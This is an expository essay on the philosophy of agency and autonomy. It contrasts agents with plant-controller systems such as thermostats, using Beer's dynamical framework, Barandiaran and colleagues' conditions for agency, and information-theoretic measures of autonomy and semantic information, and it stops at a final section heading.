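At 0.1 per second, an error of one centimetre in the starting position takes about 46 seconds to grow to a metre. At 0.3 per second, it takes about 15 seconds. Changing the program (A in Beer's terms) made a clear difference, while changing the environment (E) made almost none. Nehmzow and Walker conclude that the program influences the interaction far more than the environment does.

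The experiment is too limited to show that the behaviour is mostly due to the robot, because the three arenas were the same square with at most one obstruction, while the two programs were very different. The low exponent for wall following also depends on the environment. Nehmzow and Walker attribute it to the wall, which acts as a "physical attractor" and keeps bringing the robot back to the same path. They regard the results as preliminary and propose running both programs in a different arena.

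### The heated room in Beer's form

The main objection to using Beer's framework as an account of agents is that a plant and its controller are also two coupled systems. Wheeler even uses a plant and a controller, a steam engine and James Watt's governor, to explain coupling. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close the throttle valve, which slows the engine down. The engine's speed is a state variable of the engine and a parameter of the governor. The arms' angle is a state variable of the governor and sets the throttle, which is a parameter of the engine.

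Wheeler takes the example from the philosopher Tim van Gelder, who used it to argue against the idea that thinking is computation. Van Gelder compared Watt's governor with an imaginary computerised one that measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction, adjusts the valve and starts again. The computerised governor works in separate steps, using symbols that stand for speed and pressure, whereas in Watt's governor everything happens at once and continuously. This difference may well be important for theories of the mind. But both devices are controllers for the same engine, so whether a system works by coupling or computation can't be what distinguishes agents from controllers.

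The heated room needs only one small change to fit Beer's equations. Simple proportional control gives the thermostat no state of its own, but real devices take a moment to respond. Let q be the power that the thermostat is currently calling for, and let it approach the value K(r − T) with a short delay τ:

dq/dt = [K(r − T) − q] / τ

dT/dt = [q − k(T − T_out)] / C

| In Beer's equations | In the heated room |
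|---|---|
| Agent's state x_A | Power called for, q |
| Sensory function S(x_E) | Temperature reading, T |
| Other agent parameters u_A | Set point r, gain K, delay τ |
| Environment's state x_E | Room temperature, T |
| Motor function M(x_A) | Power supplied, q |
| Other environment parameters u_E | Heat capacity C, heat loss k, outdoor temperature T_out |

With the earlier numbers, the room still settles at 18 °C when it is 0 °C outside and at 17 °C when it is −10 °C. If the constraint is that the room settles between 16 °C and 19 °C in such weather, the thermostat has adaptive fit by Beer's definition.

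The room's steady temperature also depends on the closed loop between thermostat and room, much as the first insect's stepping depended on a closed loop. Suppose someone records the sensor's reading of 18 °C on the milder day and plays it back to the thermostat when it is −10 °C outside. The thermostat again calls for 1,800 W, and the room falls to 8 °C instead of settling at 17 °C.

The measures from chaos theory also apply to the room. A room that has settled at one temperature has a correlation dimension of 0, because its trajectory has shrunk to a point. An on-off thermostat keeps the room in a repeating cycle, which has a dimension of 1. Under proportional control with a short delay, the Lyapunov exponent is about −0.001 per second, so two runs that start a degree apart converge. These numbers describe how orderly and predictable an interaction is. A thermostat with its room can be more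 orderly than a robot, but that does not make either of them an agent.

The translation also works in the other direction. An engineer can call Beer's network a controller and the insect's legs and body its plant, and Gallagher calls such networks "controllers". The network has no set point, but neither do many optimal controllers, and the distance walked can serve as the objective. *Active Sensing Subserves Task-Level Control* includes three drawings of the same loop between an electric fish and the water. One shows the biology, another shows the central nervous system as a controller with the muscles, skeleton and water as its plant, and the third shows an agent and an environment from reinforcement learning. The two descriptions are therefore formally interchangeable, at least for systems that one can write down as two connected halves.

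The coupled view still changes what a researcher studies. The thermostat alone is just a rule that turns a low reading into a high power. Finding out whether the room stays warm requires analysing that rule together with the heater, the heat loss and the weather. Behaviour also comes to mean what the device and its surroundings do together, such as keeping a room warm or walking, rather than the device's output alone, such as switching a current or firing a motor neuron. Beer's *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems* treats the entire brain-body-environment system as the proper unit of analysis. Control engineers already analyse the two together when they choose a gain to suit the plant.

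Wheeler's possible answer to the objection is that animals' far more complex internal dynamics give them a kind of independence from their surroundings that Watt's governor lacks. The walking insect partly supports this, because some of its networks keep up a rhythm without any input, while a thermostat with a fixed reading settles at a fixed power. But a timer that switches the heating on every morning also has its own rhythm, which suggests that internal activity is not sufficient for agency, though it may be necessary. Beer has also come to expect less from the general mathematics of dynamical systems. In *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, Beer writes that the bare idea of a dynamical system is "too weak" to be a scientific theory of anything, and sketches a more specific framework instead.

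Beer's equations do not determine which of the two systems is the agent. If we swap the labels in the heated room, the room becomes an agent that senses the heater's power and acts on the thermostat through its own temperature, and both equations keep their form. The set point does not identify the agent either, because it is just another parameter, regardless of who chose it. Identifying the agent requires a further condition, such as Barandiaran and colleagues' requirement that the agent modulates how the two systems are coupled, which the environment typically does not do.

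## Who starts the interaction

Barandiaran and colleagues start from ordinary usage to decide which half of a coupled system is the agent. In ordinary usage, an agent is at least a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in some environment. Each part of this description leads to one of their three conditions.

The individuality condition requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. A table, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If an agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another, and so on. Living things avoid this regress because they keep producing their own boundaries. Robots usually count as single things only because their parts are fastened together, or because a designer judges the performance of the whole.

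Interactional asymmetry means that the agent modulates its coupling with its environment. Normativity requires the agent to do this according to a norm of its own, which it can fail to meet. The law of gravity is not a norm in this sense, because a planet cannot fail to obey it.

Barandiaran and colleagues then define the kind of organisation that could meet all three conditions. A system S is an agent, for a particular coupling with an environment E, if it has two features:

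- S is a network of processes that depend on and support one another, so that each would run down by itself, and the network also needs certain conditions that depend on E.
- S changes the constraints on its coupling with E in ways that help to maintain some of its own processes.

A living cell fits this definition, and a network of habits or of patterns in a brain might too. The definition relies heavily on self-maintenance and on norms that come from within the system. The question of who starts the interaction mostly concerns asymmetry.

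### Supplying the power

One natural answer is that the agent supplies the energy. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a founding paper of cybernetics, calls behaviour active if the object itself is the source of the output energy. The object may have taken in that energy earlier, as long as it stored the energy rather than using the input to power the output directly. A thrown stone is passive because all its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird is passive too, because it only controls energy that remains outside it.

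Rosenblueth and colleagues divided active behaviour into purposeful and random, and divided purposeful behaviour by whether it uses feedback from the goal. A target-seeking torpedo and an amoeba that follows whatever it is reacting to both show purposeful behaviour with feedback. They deliberately left how an object works inside out of the classification. They concluded that the same broad classes of behaviour occur in machines and organisms, which makes their paper a precursor of the view that agents and controllers are one kind of system.

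The energy test gives odd results for the heated room. An electric heater passes on power as it arrives from the mains, so by this test its behaviour seems to be passive, while a stove with its own tank of oil is active. The same thermostat could control either, and where the fuel is stored has little to do with who started the heating.

Some later theorists of biological agency refined the idea by proposing that an agent channels energy into processes that it then reuses to keep itself going. For example, a cell that uses energy to pump ions through its membrane is acting, whereas a cell that bursts because water flows in is only undergoing something. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that energy often identifies clear cases of agency, but think the gliding bird shows that it cannot be the criterion. The wind supplies nearly all the energy, yet the bird reaches its target by moving its wings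 slightly. We can say that these movements cause the flight, but then "cause" no longer means "supply the energy". Barandiaran and colleagues therefore treat gliding as an action, although Rosenblueth and colleagues had classed it as passive.

The same argument applies to a thermostat that uses a fraction of a watt to switch a 3,000 W heater. If steering energy from elsewhere can be an action, as in the bird's case, then the thermostat may be acting even though it produces no heat itself.

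### Moving first

Another answer is that the agent is the half that changes first. Researchers could record both halves and check whether changes in the system's internal mechanisms reliably precede and predict changes in its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues object that such methods typically assume nearly linear relationships and statistics that stay constant over time, which many real interactions lack.

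Their other objection compares a person diving into the sea with a person falling off a cliff. Apart from a split second at the edge, the two events are physically very similar, since gravity and air resistance dominate both on the way down, yet only the dive is an action. They argue that statistical measures would probably miss the difference without a large sample of nearly identical dives and falls.

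That exception weakens the objection, because divers in training do jump hundreds of times, and a recording of their leg muscles would predict each descent. The example shows that averaging influence over the whole descent is a mistake, but measuring it only at the take-off might work well. Such a measure would have to detect the moment when the diver changes the conditions of the interaction.

### Changing the terms of the coupling

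Barandiaran and colleagues build their own account of asymmetry on moments of this kind:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

The first two equations are symmetrical and have the same form as Beer's. S and E are the states of the agent and environment, F and G are their rules, and Q is the set of conditions under which these rules hold. In the third equation, the agent's own state changes some of these conditions, p, during an interval T.

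A diver standing on a cliff is at first coupled to the ground, which holds the diver up. Q includes this contact, the nearness of the edge and the pull of gravity. The diver's muscle movements are changes in S, and they change p by ending the contact. The first two equations now describe free fall. The diver cannot change gravity, so gravity belongs to Q but not to p. The same movements a few metres back from the edge would produce only a hop, so what the diver does depends on Q as well as on the muscles.

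If the ledge crumbles, the diver also loses contact with the ground, but the diver's state does not cause the change. The environment can therefore change p by accident. An agent changes p systematically and repeatedly, though not necessarily all the time. In an extreme case, it can only halt the coupling.

A person who trips and stumbles over the edge is harder to classify. The person's own leg movements end the contact, so the third equation holds, as it does for the diver. But the diver was aiming at something. Barandiaran and colleagues recognise that asymmetry does not cover this difference and leave it to the normativity condition.

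### Five cases

They apply all three conditions to five examples.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No, the container sets its limits | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes, it produces and maintains itself | No, the flow is a physical process that the cell does not direct | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell | No |
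| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes, the movements come from the person | No, they follow no norm of the person's | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No, the mother drives the coupling | Yes, its temperature stays within survivable limits | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food, guided by its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes, the swimming helps to maintain it | Yes |

The tremor fails only the normativity condition and the kitten fails only the asymmetry condition, so no condition makes the others redundant. No example fails only the individuality condition, because Barandiaran and colleagues regard individuality as a precondition for the other two.

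The reasons they give for the tremor and the bacterium are less convincing. In both cases, they count the system as the source of the interaction because it is the "energetic and dynamic source" of the movements. This is close to the energy and statistical criteria they had just rejected. They also don't say which conditions p the tremor changes, which they would need to do to apply their own equations.

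If an electric incubator with a thermostat replaced the mother, the kitten's temperature would still stay within survivable limits, and something other than the kitten would still drive the coupling. So the kitten's row in the table would stay the same.

### The thermostat as the active side

The equations also fit an on-off thermostat. Suppose it switches the heater on when the metal strip inside it cools to 19.5 °C, and off when the strip warms to 20.5 °C. Let S be the strip's temperature, T the room's temperature and τ the short delay with which the strip follows the room. The heater's power is p, either 3,000 W or nothing:

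dS/dt = (T − S) / τ

C dT/dt = p − k(T − T_out)

p changes to 3,000 W when S falls to 19.5 °C, and to 0 W when S rises to 20.5 °C

In the same room as before, with 0 °C outside, the heater takes about 17 minutes to warm the room by that one degree, and the room takes about 8 minutes to cool again. The thermostat therefore switches the heater on and off nearly 60 times a day. It changes a condition of the room's behaviour systematically and repeatedly, according to its own state. The room can change the heater's power only through the thermostat or by accident, for example when damp blows a fuse. On a plain reading of the third equation, the thermostat is the active side.

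The third equation requires only that the change depend on S, and S may itself depend on the environment. The thermostat therefore satisfies it even though its strip only follows the room's temperature, which might suggest that the room does the switching. The bacterium's swimming also depends on its environment, through the chemicals around it. Its metabolism affects its swimming too, whereas the thermostat's response depends only on temperature, but this is a difference in how much the internal state contributes.

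A more serious difficulty is that we can rewrite the thermostat's equations so that the heater's power is part of the thermostat's state. Then p is an ordinary variable rather than a condition of the coupling, and only two coupled systems remain. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the choice between parameter and variable is often up to the modeller. They point out that some constraints, such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge, are hard to rewrite this way, but as we have seen, the heater's power is not.

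Proportional control shows how much can depend on this choice. In the earlier example, a proportional thermostat settled at a steady heater power of 1,800 W. An engineer could get the same average power from the 3,000 W heater by switching it on for six seconds out of every ten, and the room's temperature would vary by less than a hundredth of a degree. Steady heating looks like an ordinary coupling between variables, while switched heating looks like repeated modulation. It would be strange if only one of them were an active source of the interaction.

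Asymmetry alone excludes the thermostat only under some descriptions, if at all, so excluding it depends on the other two conditions. The thermostat does not produce or maintain its own boundary, and the installer decides whether the heater counts as part of it. Its 20 °C norm comes from whoever set the dial. Barandiaran and colleagues state that systems that satisfy only norms imposed from outside are not models of agency.

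Barandiaran and colleagues add in a footnote that even a subsystem inside an organism acts on it like an external constraint if it regulates by a fixed norm, whatever state the organism is in. A thermostat would therefore not become an agent if someone implanted it in an animal. Reflexes are a problem for this view because they can work independently of the rest of the body and still help the animal survive. The paper leaves the status of reflexes open.

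Who started the heating on a cold night depends on the interval T. Over the eight minutes before the heater comes on, the thermostat's state causes the change. Over the whole winter, the person who installed the thermostat and set its dial changed the conditions under which it interacts with the room. A controller can therefore start each episode of an interaction that someone else set up.

### Measuring how much a system determines itself

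Barandiaran and colleagues want a definition that anyone could apply to a set of unlabelled equations to find the agent, its environment and its norms almost automatically. They concede that their definition does not yet allow this, and suggest studying how measures of energy and information relate to modulation. Several researchers have proposed measures of autonomy that do not depend on the notion of modulation.

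Seth (2007), in *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling*, adapted Granger causality, a statistical method that asks whether one series of data helps to predict another. The measure, called G-autonomy, compares two predictions of a system's future. One uses only the past of external variables, and the other adds the system's own past:

G-autonomy = ln(variance of the errors without the system's own past / variance of the errors with it)

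G-autonomy is zero if a system's own past does not help predict its future, and about 0.69 if it halves the variance of the prediction errors. *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) found that evolutionary adaptation increased G-autonomy in a simulation of predators and prey, which suggests that the measure tracks something biologically interesting. But a hot brick would also score high, because its temperature a minute from now depends much more on its present temperature than on the last few readings of the air around it. A high score can therefore reflect slowness rather than autonomy.

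Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, used information theory instead. Their measure is

A_m = H(V_t | E_{t−1}, …, E_{t−m}) − H(V_t | V_{t−1}, E_{t−1}, …, E_{t−m})

V_t is the system's state at time t, and the E terms are the last m states of the environment. H is the remaining uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. A_m is therefore how much the system's previous state reduces the uncertainty that remains once the environment's history is known.

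For the on-off thermostat in steady weather, with one reading a minute, the result depends on m. A single temperature reading usually doesn't show whether the heater is on, because the room passes through 20 °C both while warming and while cooling. The thermostat's previous state does show this, so A_1 is about three quarters of a bit. Two successive readings show whether the room is getting warmer, and therefore whether the heater is on, so A_2 is practically zero.

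The score disappears because the thermostat's own effect on the room is now part of the environment's history. Bertschinger and colleagues anticipated this problem. Their measure works well when the system cannot influence its environment and the two do not act in combination. If the system fully controls its environment, they recommend ignoring the environment's history and measuring only how much information one state of the system gives about the next. For the thermostat, this is about half a bit. When the system and its environment influence each other, as the thermostat and the heated room do, a record alone does not show which one caused the correlations.

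They also define a causal version, based on interventions, for systems whose mechanism is known. In the heated room, someone could hold the strip at exactly 20 °C. The heater would then stay on if it was on and off if it was off, so the thermostat's previous state does make a difference. Even the causal version has trouble when an effect requires both the system and the environment, because neither alone is responsible for it.

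In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) tested measures of both kinds on small simulated agents with at most four internal units. Each agent had to follow a path on which symbols marked the left and right turns. The symbols' meanings were fixed in the easiest version of the task but varied from trial to trial in the two harder versions, so agents there had to work out the meanings and remember them, or find a way around the problem. Albantakis ran 150 evolutionary searches and analysed the 97 resulting agents that could complete every path.

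With a history of four steps, the measure based on observation was close to zero in the easiest version and about one bit in the harder ones. It hardly varied among agents on the same version. The one bit was probably the memory of what a symbol meant. Since the agents had obtained this information from their surroundings, a longer history might have reduced the score to zero. Albantakis notes that with a long enough history, the measure may capture only random noise inside the system.

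The causal version of the measure varied considerably among agents that all completed the same version of the task. So did another causal measure, which estimates how much an agent's internal units contribute to the direct causes of its movements. Of these measures, this second one is probably the most relevant to who starts an action, and it did not correlate with the other measures of autonomy. Albantakis concludes that two systems with equivalent behaviour can differ widely in autonomy. If this is right, Rosenblueth and colleagues' classification by inputs and outputs cannot determine which systems are autonomous.

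None of these results shows that a system with a high score is an agent in the sense of the 2009 definition. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, distinguish behavioural autonomy, which concerns what a system does, from constitutive autonomy, which concerns how it comes to exist as a system. They observe that researchers who study behavioural autonomy tend to play down the difference between artificial and biological agents, while those who study constitutive autonomy treat it as absolute. Albantakis's agents do nothing to maintain themselves, and their networks stay fixed throughout their lives, so the comparison does not address constitutive autonomy.

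### A thinner notion from active matter

Research on active matter supports asking for much less. Physicists use this term for collections of units that each spend energy to move themselves, such as starlings, bacteria and oil droplets driven by chemical reactions. In the Vicsek model, a standard model of such groups, every unit moves at a constant speed and regularly adjusts its direction:

new direction = average direction of the neighbours + random error

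The whole group ends up moving the same way when the random error is small, but this order breaks down above a certain level of error. The model contains no leader, memory or goal, yet researchers use it for birds and bacteria as well as lifeless particles. Real oil droplets also move together. If the walls on either side of them are far enough apart, they form stable bands that can pass through oncoming bands and re-form afterwards, but the bands soon scatter if the walls are closer.

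Living and lifeless units form such similar patterns that a researcher can often explain a pattern without deciding whether the units have norms or goals. A definition of an agent that excluded droplets would separate cases that may have the same explanation. It therefore seems better to call an individual an agent if it produces its own activity with its own energy, and to add memory, goals or norms only when an explanation needs them. The droplets also suggest that looking for the individual that starts an activity can be misleading. Whether the droplets form a stable band depends on how they affect one another and on the distance between the walls, so no single droplet is the source of the band.

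This is a good argument about how to study groups, but a much weaker one about what an agent is. A model that works for both bacteria and droplets shows that moving in formation does not require norms, but bacteria may still have them. The thin definition also brings back the energy criterion and its problems, since a starling would be less of an agent while gliding than while flapping its wings.

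Barandiaran and colleagues could accept most of the research without accepting the thin definition. They allow that researchers can use a model to study some aspects of agency even if it doesn't meet all three conditions, and they mention self-propelled oil droplets among the models used to study how a system's self-production relates to its behaviour. However, the thin definition is too broad to separate agents from plant-controller systems, because it includes a battery-powered robot with an ordinary controller as well as a bacterium, and even a wind-up toy car until its spring runs down.

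## What keeps the interaction going

Under Smithers's definition, an agent must not only start interacting with its environment but also "sustain, and maintain" that interaction. A wind-up toy car falls short because it sets off under its own power but soon stops. The requirement could mean that the system runs without a pause, that it acts in ways that affect what it senses next, or that it keeps itself in existence. A thermostat runs all winter and affects its own next temperature reading, but it does nothing to keep itself in existence.

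### Why a payroll program fails and a thermostat passes

Franklin and Graesser wanted to separate agents from ordinary programs. They started from cases that seemed clear: people, most animals, some mobile robots, and certain programs that inhabit a file system or a simulated world. (They wrote "most" because some animals, such as the sea squirt, act during only part of their lives.) They then looked for what these cases share:

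- Each is part of an environment, which it senses and acts on without anyone having to feed it input or interpret its output.
- Each pursues its own agenda, which may come from evolution or from a designer.
- Each acts over a period of time.
- What each does now can change what it senses later.

In their definition, an autonomous agent is any system with these features.

A payroll program comes close to being an agent. It reads the hours people have worked and sends out payments, which could be described as sensing and acting. But its payments do not normally affect the figures it reads next, and it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. Most ordinary programs fail to be agents for one or both of these reasons. The task alone does not determine whether a program is an agent. A spell checker run on a finished document is not one, while a spell checker that corrects text as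 someone types might be. Surroundings also matter, since a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in the dark.

The thermostat meets every criterion. Franklin and Graesser put it at the bottom of a scale with humans at the top, and remark that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes". They also admit that their class of agents is probably too large to be useful without further restrictions.

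The ban on pauses is hard to apply strictly, because many thermostats also sleep. A battery-powered one can save energy by waking once a minute to read the temperature. In the heated room, with the 3,000 W heater and 0 °C outside, the temperature changes by at most about 0.12 °C in that minute, so nobody would notice. If the thermostat woke only once a day, the room could reach 30 °C one day and fall almost to 0 °C the next. Whether a pause matters depends on how quickly the environment changes.

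The remaining requirement is that actions affect later input, which engineers call a closed loop. Suppose a firm changes its payroll program so that it lowers the overtime rate whenever last month's overtime went over budget. Employees respond, so the next month's figures depend on the program's last output, and a monthly run is frequent enough. The program now seems to qualify as an agent, and an engineer would call it a controller. Franklin and Graesser's test separates closed loops from open ones, so it groups every feedback controller with animals. The thermostat is therefore a typical agent under their definition rather than a borderline one.

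### What a cell has to keep doing

The third meaning of "sustain" is much more demanding. Three chemical reactions are enough to sketch a cell that keeps itself in existence:

A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food, W is waste, and M is the material of the cell's membrane. One full cycle turns a molecule of A and a molecule of food into two molecules of A, one of membrane and one of waste. The network therefore produces more of its own ingredients and the membrane around them. The membrane keeps A, B and C close enough together to react, but it breaks down over time, so the reactions have to keep replacing it. If the food runs out, all the A turns into B, all the B turns into C, and the reactions stop. The membrane then decays and its contents drift apart.

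Barandiaran and colleagues mean this kind of organisation when they require an agent to be an individual. The mutual dependence of its processes also shows where the individual ends. The cell depends on its food, but the food does not depend on the cell, so the food belongs to the environment.

A cell like this cannot stay passive for long, because it uses up the food around it and a current may carry it into something poisonous. Real cells pump ions through their membranes to keep internal concentrations within bounds, and a bacterium changes how its flagella rotate so that it tends to end up where there is more food. Such actions are among the processes that keep the network going. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore hold that an agent's actions help to produce the individual that acts, so the agent does not have its individuality before it starts to act.

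The philosopher Hans Jonas distinguished organisms, which own their identity, from artefacts, whose identity is accorded to them by people. A thermostat's metal strip, dial and case, for example, hold together whether or not it is working, and it could lie in a drawer for decades. Some bacteria can survive for years as spores, but they aren't acting then either. Factory workers made the thermostat's parts, a power station supplies its current, and an electrician replaces whatever breaks. If the heater fails, the thermostat keeps signalling for heat and is undamaged.

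One could object that a thermostat's survival does depend on what it does, because people throw out thermostats that work badly. In a cold climate, those people may also depend on the heating, so perhaps the household and its heating form one self-maintaining system that includes the thermostat. Tomczyk argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that an account of agency based on self-maintenance can count combinations of people and machines as autonomous agents, whereas one based on intentions cannot. Even then, the agent would be the household, and the thermostat would be more like one of its organs.

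### Keeping to a law and making one

According to the review *Autonomy*, Smithers had a less demanding standard in 1992, applying the word "autonomous" to systems that achieve tasks reliably and robustly in particular real environments, as a good thermostat does. By 1997, Smithers thought that such loose usage had deprived robotics of an important concept. Roboticists used the word in many ways, but other terms better expressed every distinction they drew with it. In biology, philosophy, ethics and law, by contrast, Smithers found essentially one idea, making one's own law, together with the closely related idea of having one's own identity.

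A thermostat is self-regulating. It corrects departures from 20 °C but cannot replace 20 °C with a rule of its own. Smithers held that the robots built so far had not gone beyond self-regulation, and that they would need to in order to cope where people live and work. The large-scale structure of these places is stable, since walls and streets mostly stay where they are. But local details vary a lot and unpredictably, as when people move chairs or leave bags in a corridor, so a robot there will often meet situations it has never experienced.

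This is a good reason to want robots that can change their behaviour, but a weaker reason to want robots that make their own laws. Adaptive controllers and reinforcement learners already change their behaviour while pursuing an objective that somebody else set. Smithers could reply that a designer still has to foresee what kind of thing will change, and that sooner or later the objective will be wrong, as when a thermostat keeps heating a house after the owners have moved out. But most owners would rather turn down the dial themselves than have a thermostat that sets its own target temperature. Even if Smithers is right about what autonomy is, useful robots may not need it.

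### Scrambling what a system knows

If an agent acts in order to stay in existence, then what it knows about its surroundings should help it to do so. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, turned this idea into a measure. They compare a system as it is with an imagined version in which someone has scrambled the information it holds about its environment:

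ΔV = V(actual system at time τ) − V(scrambled system at time τ)

V is viability, or how far the system still exists, and τ is a time the researcher chooses. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy for V. Entropy measures how widely a system's possible states spread out, and a system that falls apart can end up in far more states than one that stays together. The measure applies to any physical system, and they illustrate it with a rock, a hurricane and a bird that hides food. The last row of the table applies the same reasoning to the heated room.

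| System | How to scramble its information | Effect on its survival |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, over a year | Swap rocks between fields | Almost none |
| Hurricane, over an hour | Move it to another area with warm sea and cool air | Almost none |
| Food-hiding bird, over a year | Put it in a random forest | It cannot find its stores and is more likely to die |
| Thermostat, over a winter | Connect it to a sensor in another house | Almost none |

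A hurricane keeps itself going by drawing energy from the temperature difference between sea and air. But it needs no information about where it is, and it can do nothing when conditions change.

In a small simulation, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five places, one of which, chosen at random, contains food. The agent knows where the food is, moves toward it, and eats when it is within one place of it. It dies if it goes five steps without eating. Since the five places are equally likely to hold the food, knowing which one does is worth log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits of information.

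Now scramble all of this information, so that the agent heads for a random place. If the food is in one of the three middle places, the agent can reach it from where it stands and survives anyway. If the food is at one end, the agent survives only if it happens to set off in that direction, which it does for two of the five possible targets. Its chance of eating is

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76

The risk of starving has gone from almost zero to 24%. A dead agent in this model has 100 bits of internal entropy and a live one has none, so the expected loss is roughly 24 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's full calculation gives 22.1 bits.

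The agent needs only some of its information about where the food is. It has to tell the left end, the middle and the right end apart, but it can lose track of which of the three middle places holds the food without harm. That distinction takes about 1.37 bits, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert call semantic information because it affects the agent's existence. In another version, the agent moves away from where it believes the food to be. The value of its information is then −13.7 bits, so it would do better with no information about the food's location.

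These figures compare viability at one fixed time. One can measure how much sooner a system stops by comparing expected lifetimes instead, as Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) did in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*. Their simulated forager burns fuel as it moves, turns towards any food it detects and dies when its fuel runs out. They added random errors to the direction in which it turned, at 200 levels, and ran the simulation 10,000 times at each. Small errors hardly affected how long the forager lived, but above a critical level its lifetime fell sharply. Geometry makes it plausible that small errors matter little, because if the forager can detect food at ten times the distance at which it can collect it, it can be almost 6 degrees off course and still reach the food.

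*Semantic Information in MC* (2024) reports a similar pattern for a simulated bacterium that swims towards nutrients. The bacterium was almost as viable with the five next-best levels of sensing as with the best one, but much less viable with the four worst.

### Whose survival the information serves

Connecting a thermostat to a sensor in another house will make the room too hot or too cold, but it won't make the thermostat any less likely to be working in spring. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention a medical device with the same structure, an artificial pancreas that measures a person's blood glucose and delivers insulin. Scrambling its readings would endanger the patient but wouldn't harm the device. Whichever vocabulary one prefers, a bacterium differs from a typical controller because it uses information to keep itself in order, while the controller uses information to keep its plant in order.

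A system can be both an agent and a plant-controller system. *The Physics of Life* (2025) describes applying the measure to Daisyworld, a model of a planet where dark daisies absorb sunlight and light ones reflect it, which changes the temperature. The daisies regulate temperature, as a thermostat does, but they die if the temperature gets too far out of range.

Robots that recharge themselves, like those Steels described, are harder to classify. If someone scrambled its information about where its charging station is, such a robot would soon stop, so it seems to do far better than a thermostat on this measure. But a robot with a flat battery has not obviously ceased to exist, since anyone can recharge it, whereas nobody can restart a cell that has starved and disintegrated. Sowinski and colleagues count an agent without fuel as dead, and on that definition the robot's information keeps it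 alive. If existing only means that the parts hold together, the robot's information contributes about as little to its existence as the thermostat's does.

The result therefore depends on the viability function, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses it. They argue that this is less arbitrary than choosing a goal for the system, because a viability function has to make sense for any physical system and almost every goal requires staying in existence. Their own function is based on low entropy, and they point out that a system could keep its entropy low without remaining the same thing, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy.

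They also suggest that the more semantic information a system has, the more it is an autonomous agent. Researchers could then look for agents by trying different boundaries and timescales and seeing which give the most semantic information, without deciding in advance where the agent ends.

### Habits that maintain themselves

A robot's behaviour might sustain itself, even though its body does not rebuild itself. *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior* (Egbert and Barandiaran, 2014) compares a habit to a footpath across a field. People prefer to walk where the grass is thin, and their walking keeps it thin.

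In one model, a point represents all of a simulated robot's sensor readings and motor settings at one moment. For a robot with one light sensor and one motor, the point lies on a plane. The point traces a path as these values change, and the controller leaves markers along it. Each marker stores a position, the direction and speed with which the state was changing there, and a weight. When the robot returns to a similar state, nearby markers make its motors change much as they did before, and this repetition strengthens the path. Markers that the robot does not revisit lose their influence.

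The behaviour and the markers produce each other, so neither lasts without the other. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* compares the role of such a habit in mental life to that of the cell in biology.

In *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, Egbert (2018) argues that some of these patterns qualify as autonomous individuals by Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, and can adapt to environmental changes in ways that help them persist. The individual here is a pattern that runs through the controller, the robot's body and its surroundings, rather than the robot itself. Which patterns can last also depends on the robot's senses. In *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box*, a robot that could see and a robot that could hear developed different kinds of habits.

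An on-off thermostat also repeats a cycle, but that cycle isn't a habit in this sense. If someone switches the heating off for the summer, the same cycle returns in autumn because the rule that produces it is built into the metal strip. A robot, by contrast, would lose its habit if someone held it still for long enough.

It is less clear that these patterns are agents. One weak objection is that a programmer wrote the rule that repetition strengthens a path, but cells also depend on chemical laws they did not create. A more serious problem is that an agent has to modulate its coupling with the environment, and a habit already consists of such a coupling. Egbert's claim requires a way to distinguish the habit from the changes it makes to itself.

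### The objection that almost no artefact qualifies

Critics of the self-maintenance standard point out that it excludes nearly everything people have built. Francisco Varela, Humberto Maturana and Ricardo Uribe, who helped found the standard and published an early computer model of a self-producing system in 1974, also held that robots are not autonomous, because their operation has nothing to do with their continued existence as single things. According to *Autonomy*, the drawback is that if only organisms qualify, most research on artificial life can contribute nothing to explaining autonomy.

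Defenders reply that the standard does not require life. Barandiaran and colleagues say that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and Tomczyk notes that their three conditions do not mention life. The standard also does not rule out artefacts in principle. Varela thought that people could build self-producing systems, and chemists have worked on cell-like ones in the laboratory since the early 1990s. Defenders also complain that looser standards are so easy to meet that some writers apply the term "autonomous agent" even to remotely controlled robots, such as a Mars explorer. *Autonomy* accepts this complaint.

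The critics still have a good point, because the strict standard doesn't distinguish a rover that plans its own route across Mars from a thermostat. Both fail the standard since neither produces itself, yet they differ in ways that matter to anyone who builds or uses either. *Autonomy* therefore proposes treating behavioural and constitutive autonomy as separate scales. The rover would be far ahead of the thermostat on the behavioural scale and level with it on the constitutive one.

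Researchers disagree about whether the constitutive scale has any intermediate points. Varela insisted that a system either produces itself or does not. The philosopher Mark Bickhard allowed for degrees, depending on how a system contributes to its own persistence. On his view, a robot that finds its own charging station would rank a little above a thermostat. But a thermostat could match the robot fairly easily, for example by keeping the room just warm enough to protect its own battery.

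## Where the goal comes from

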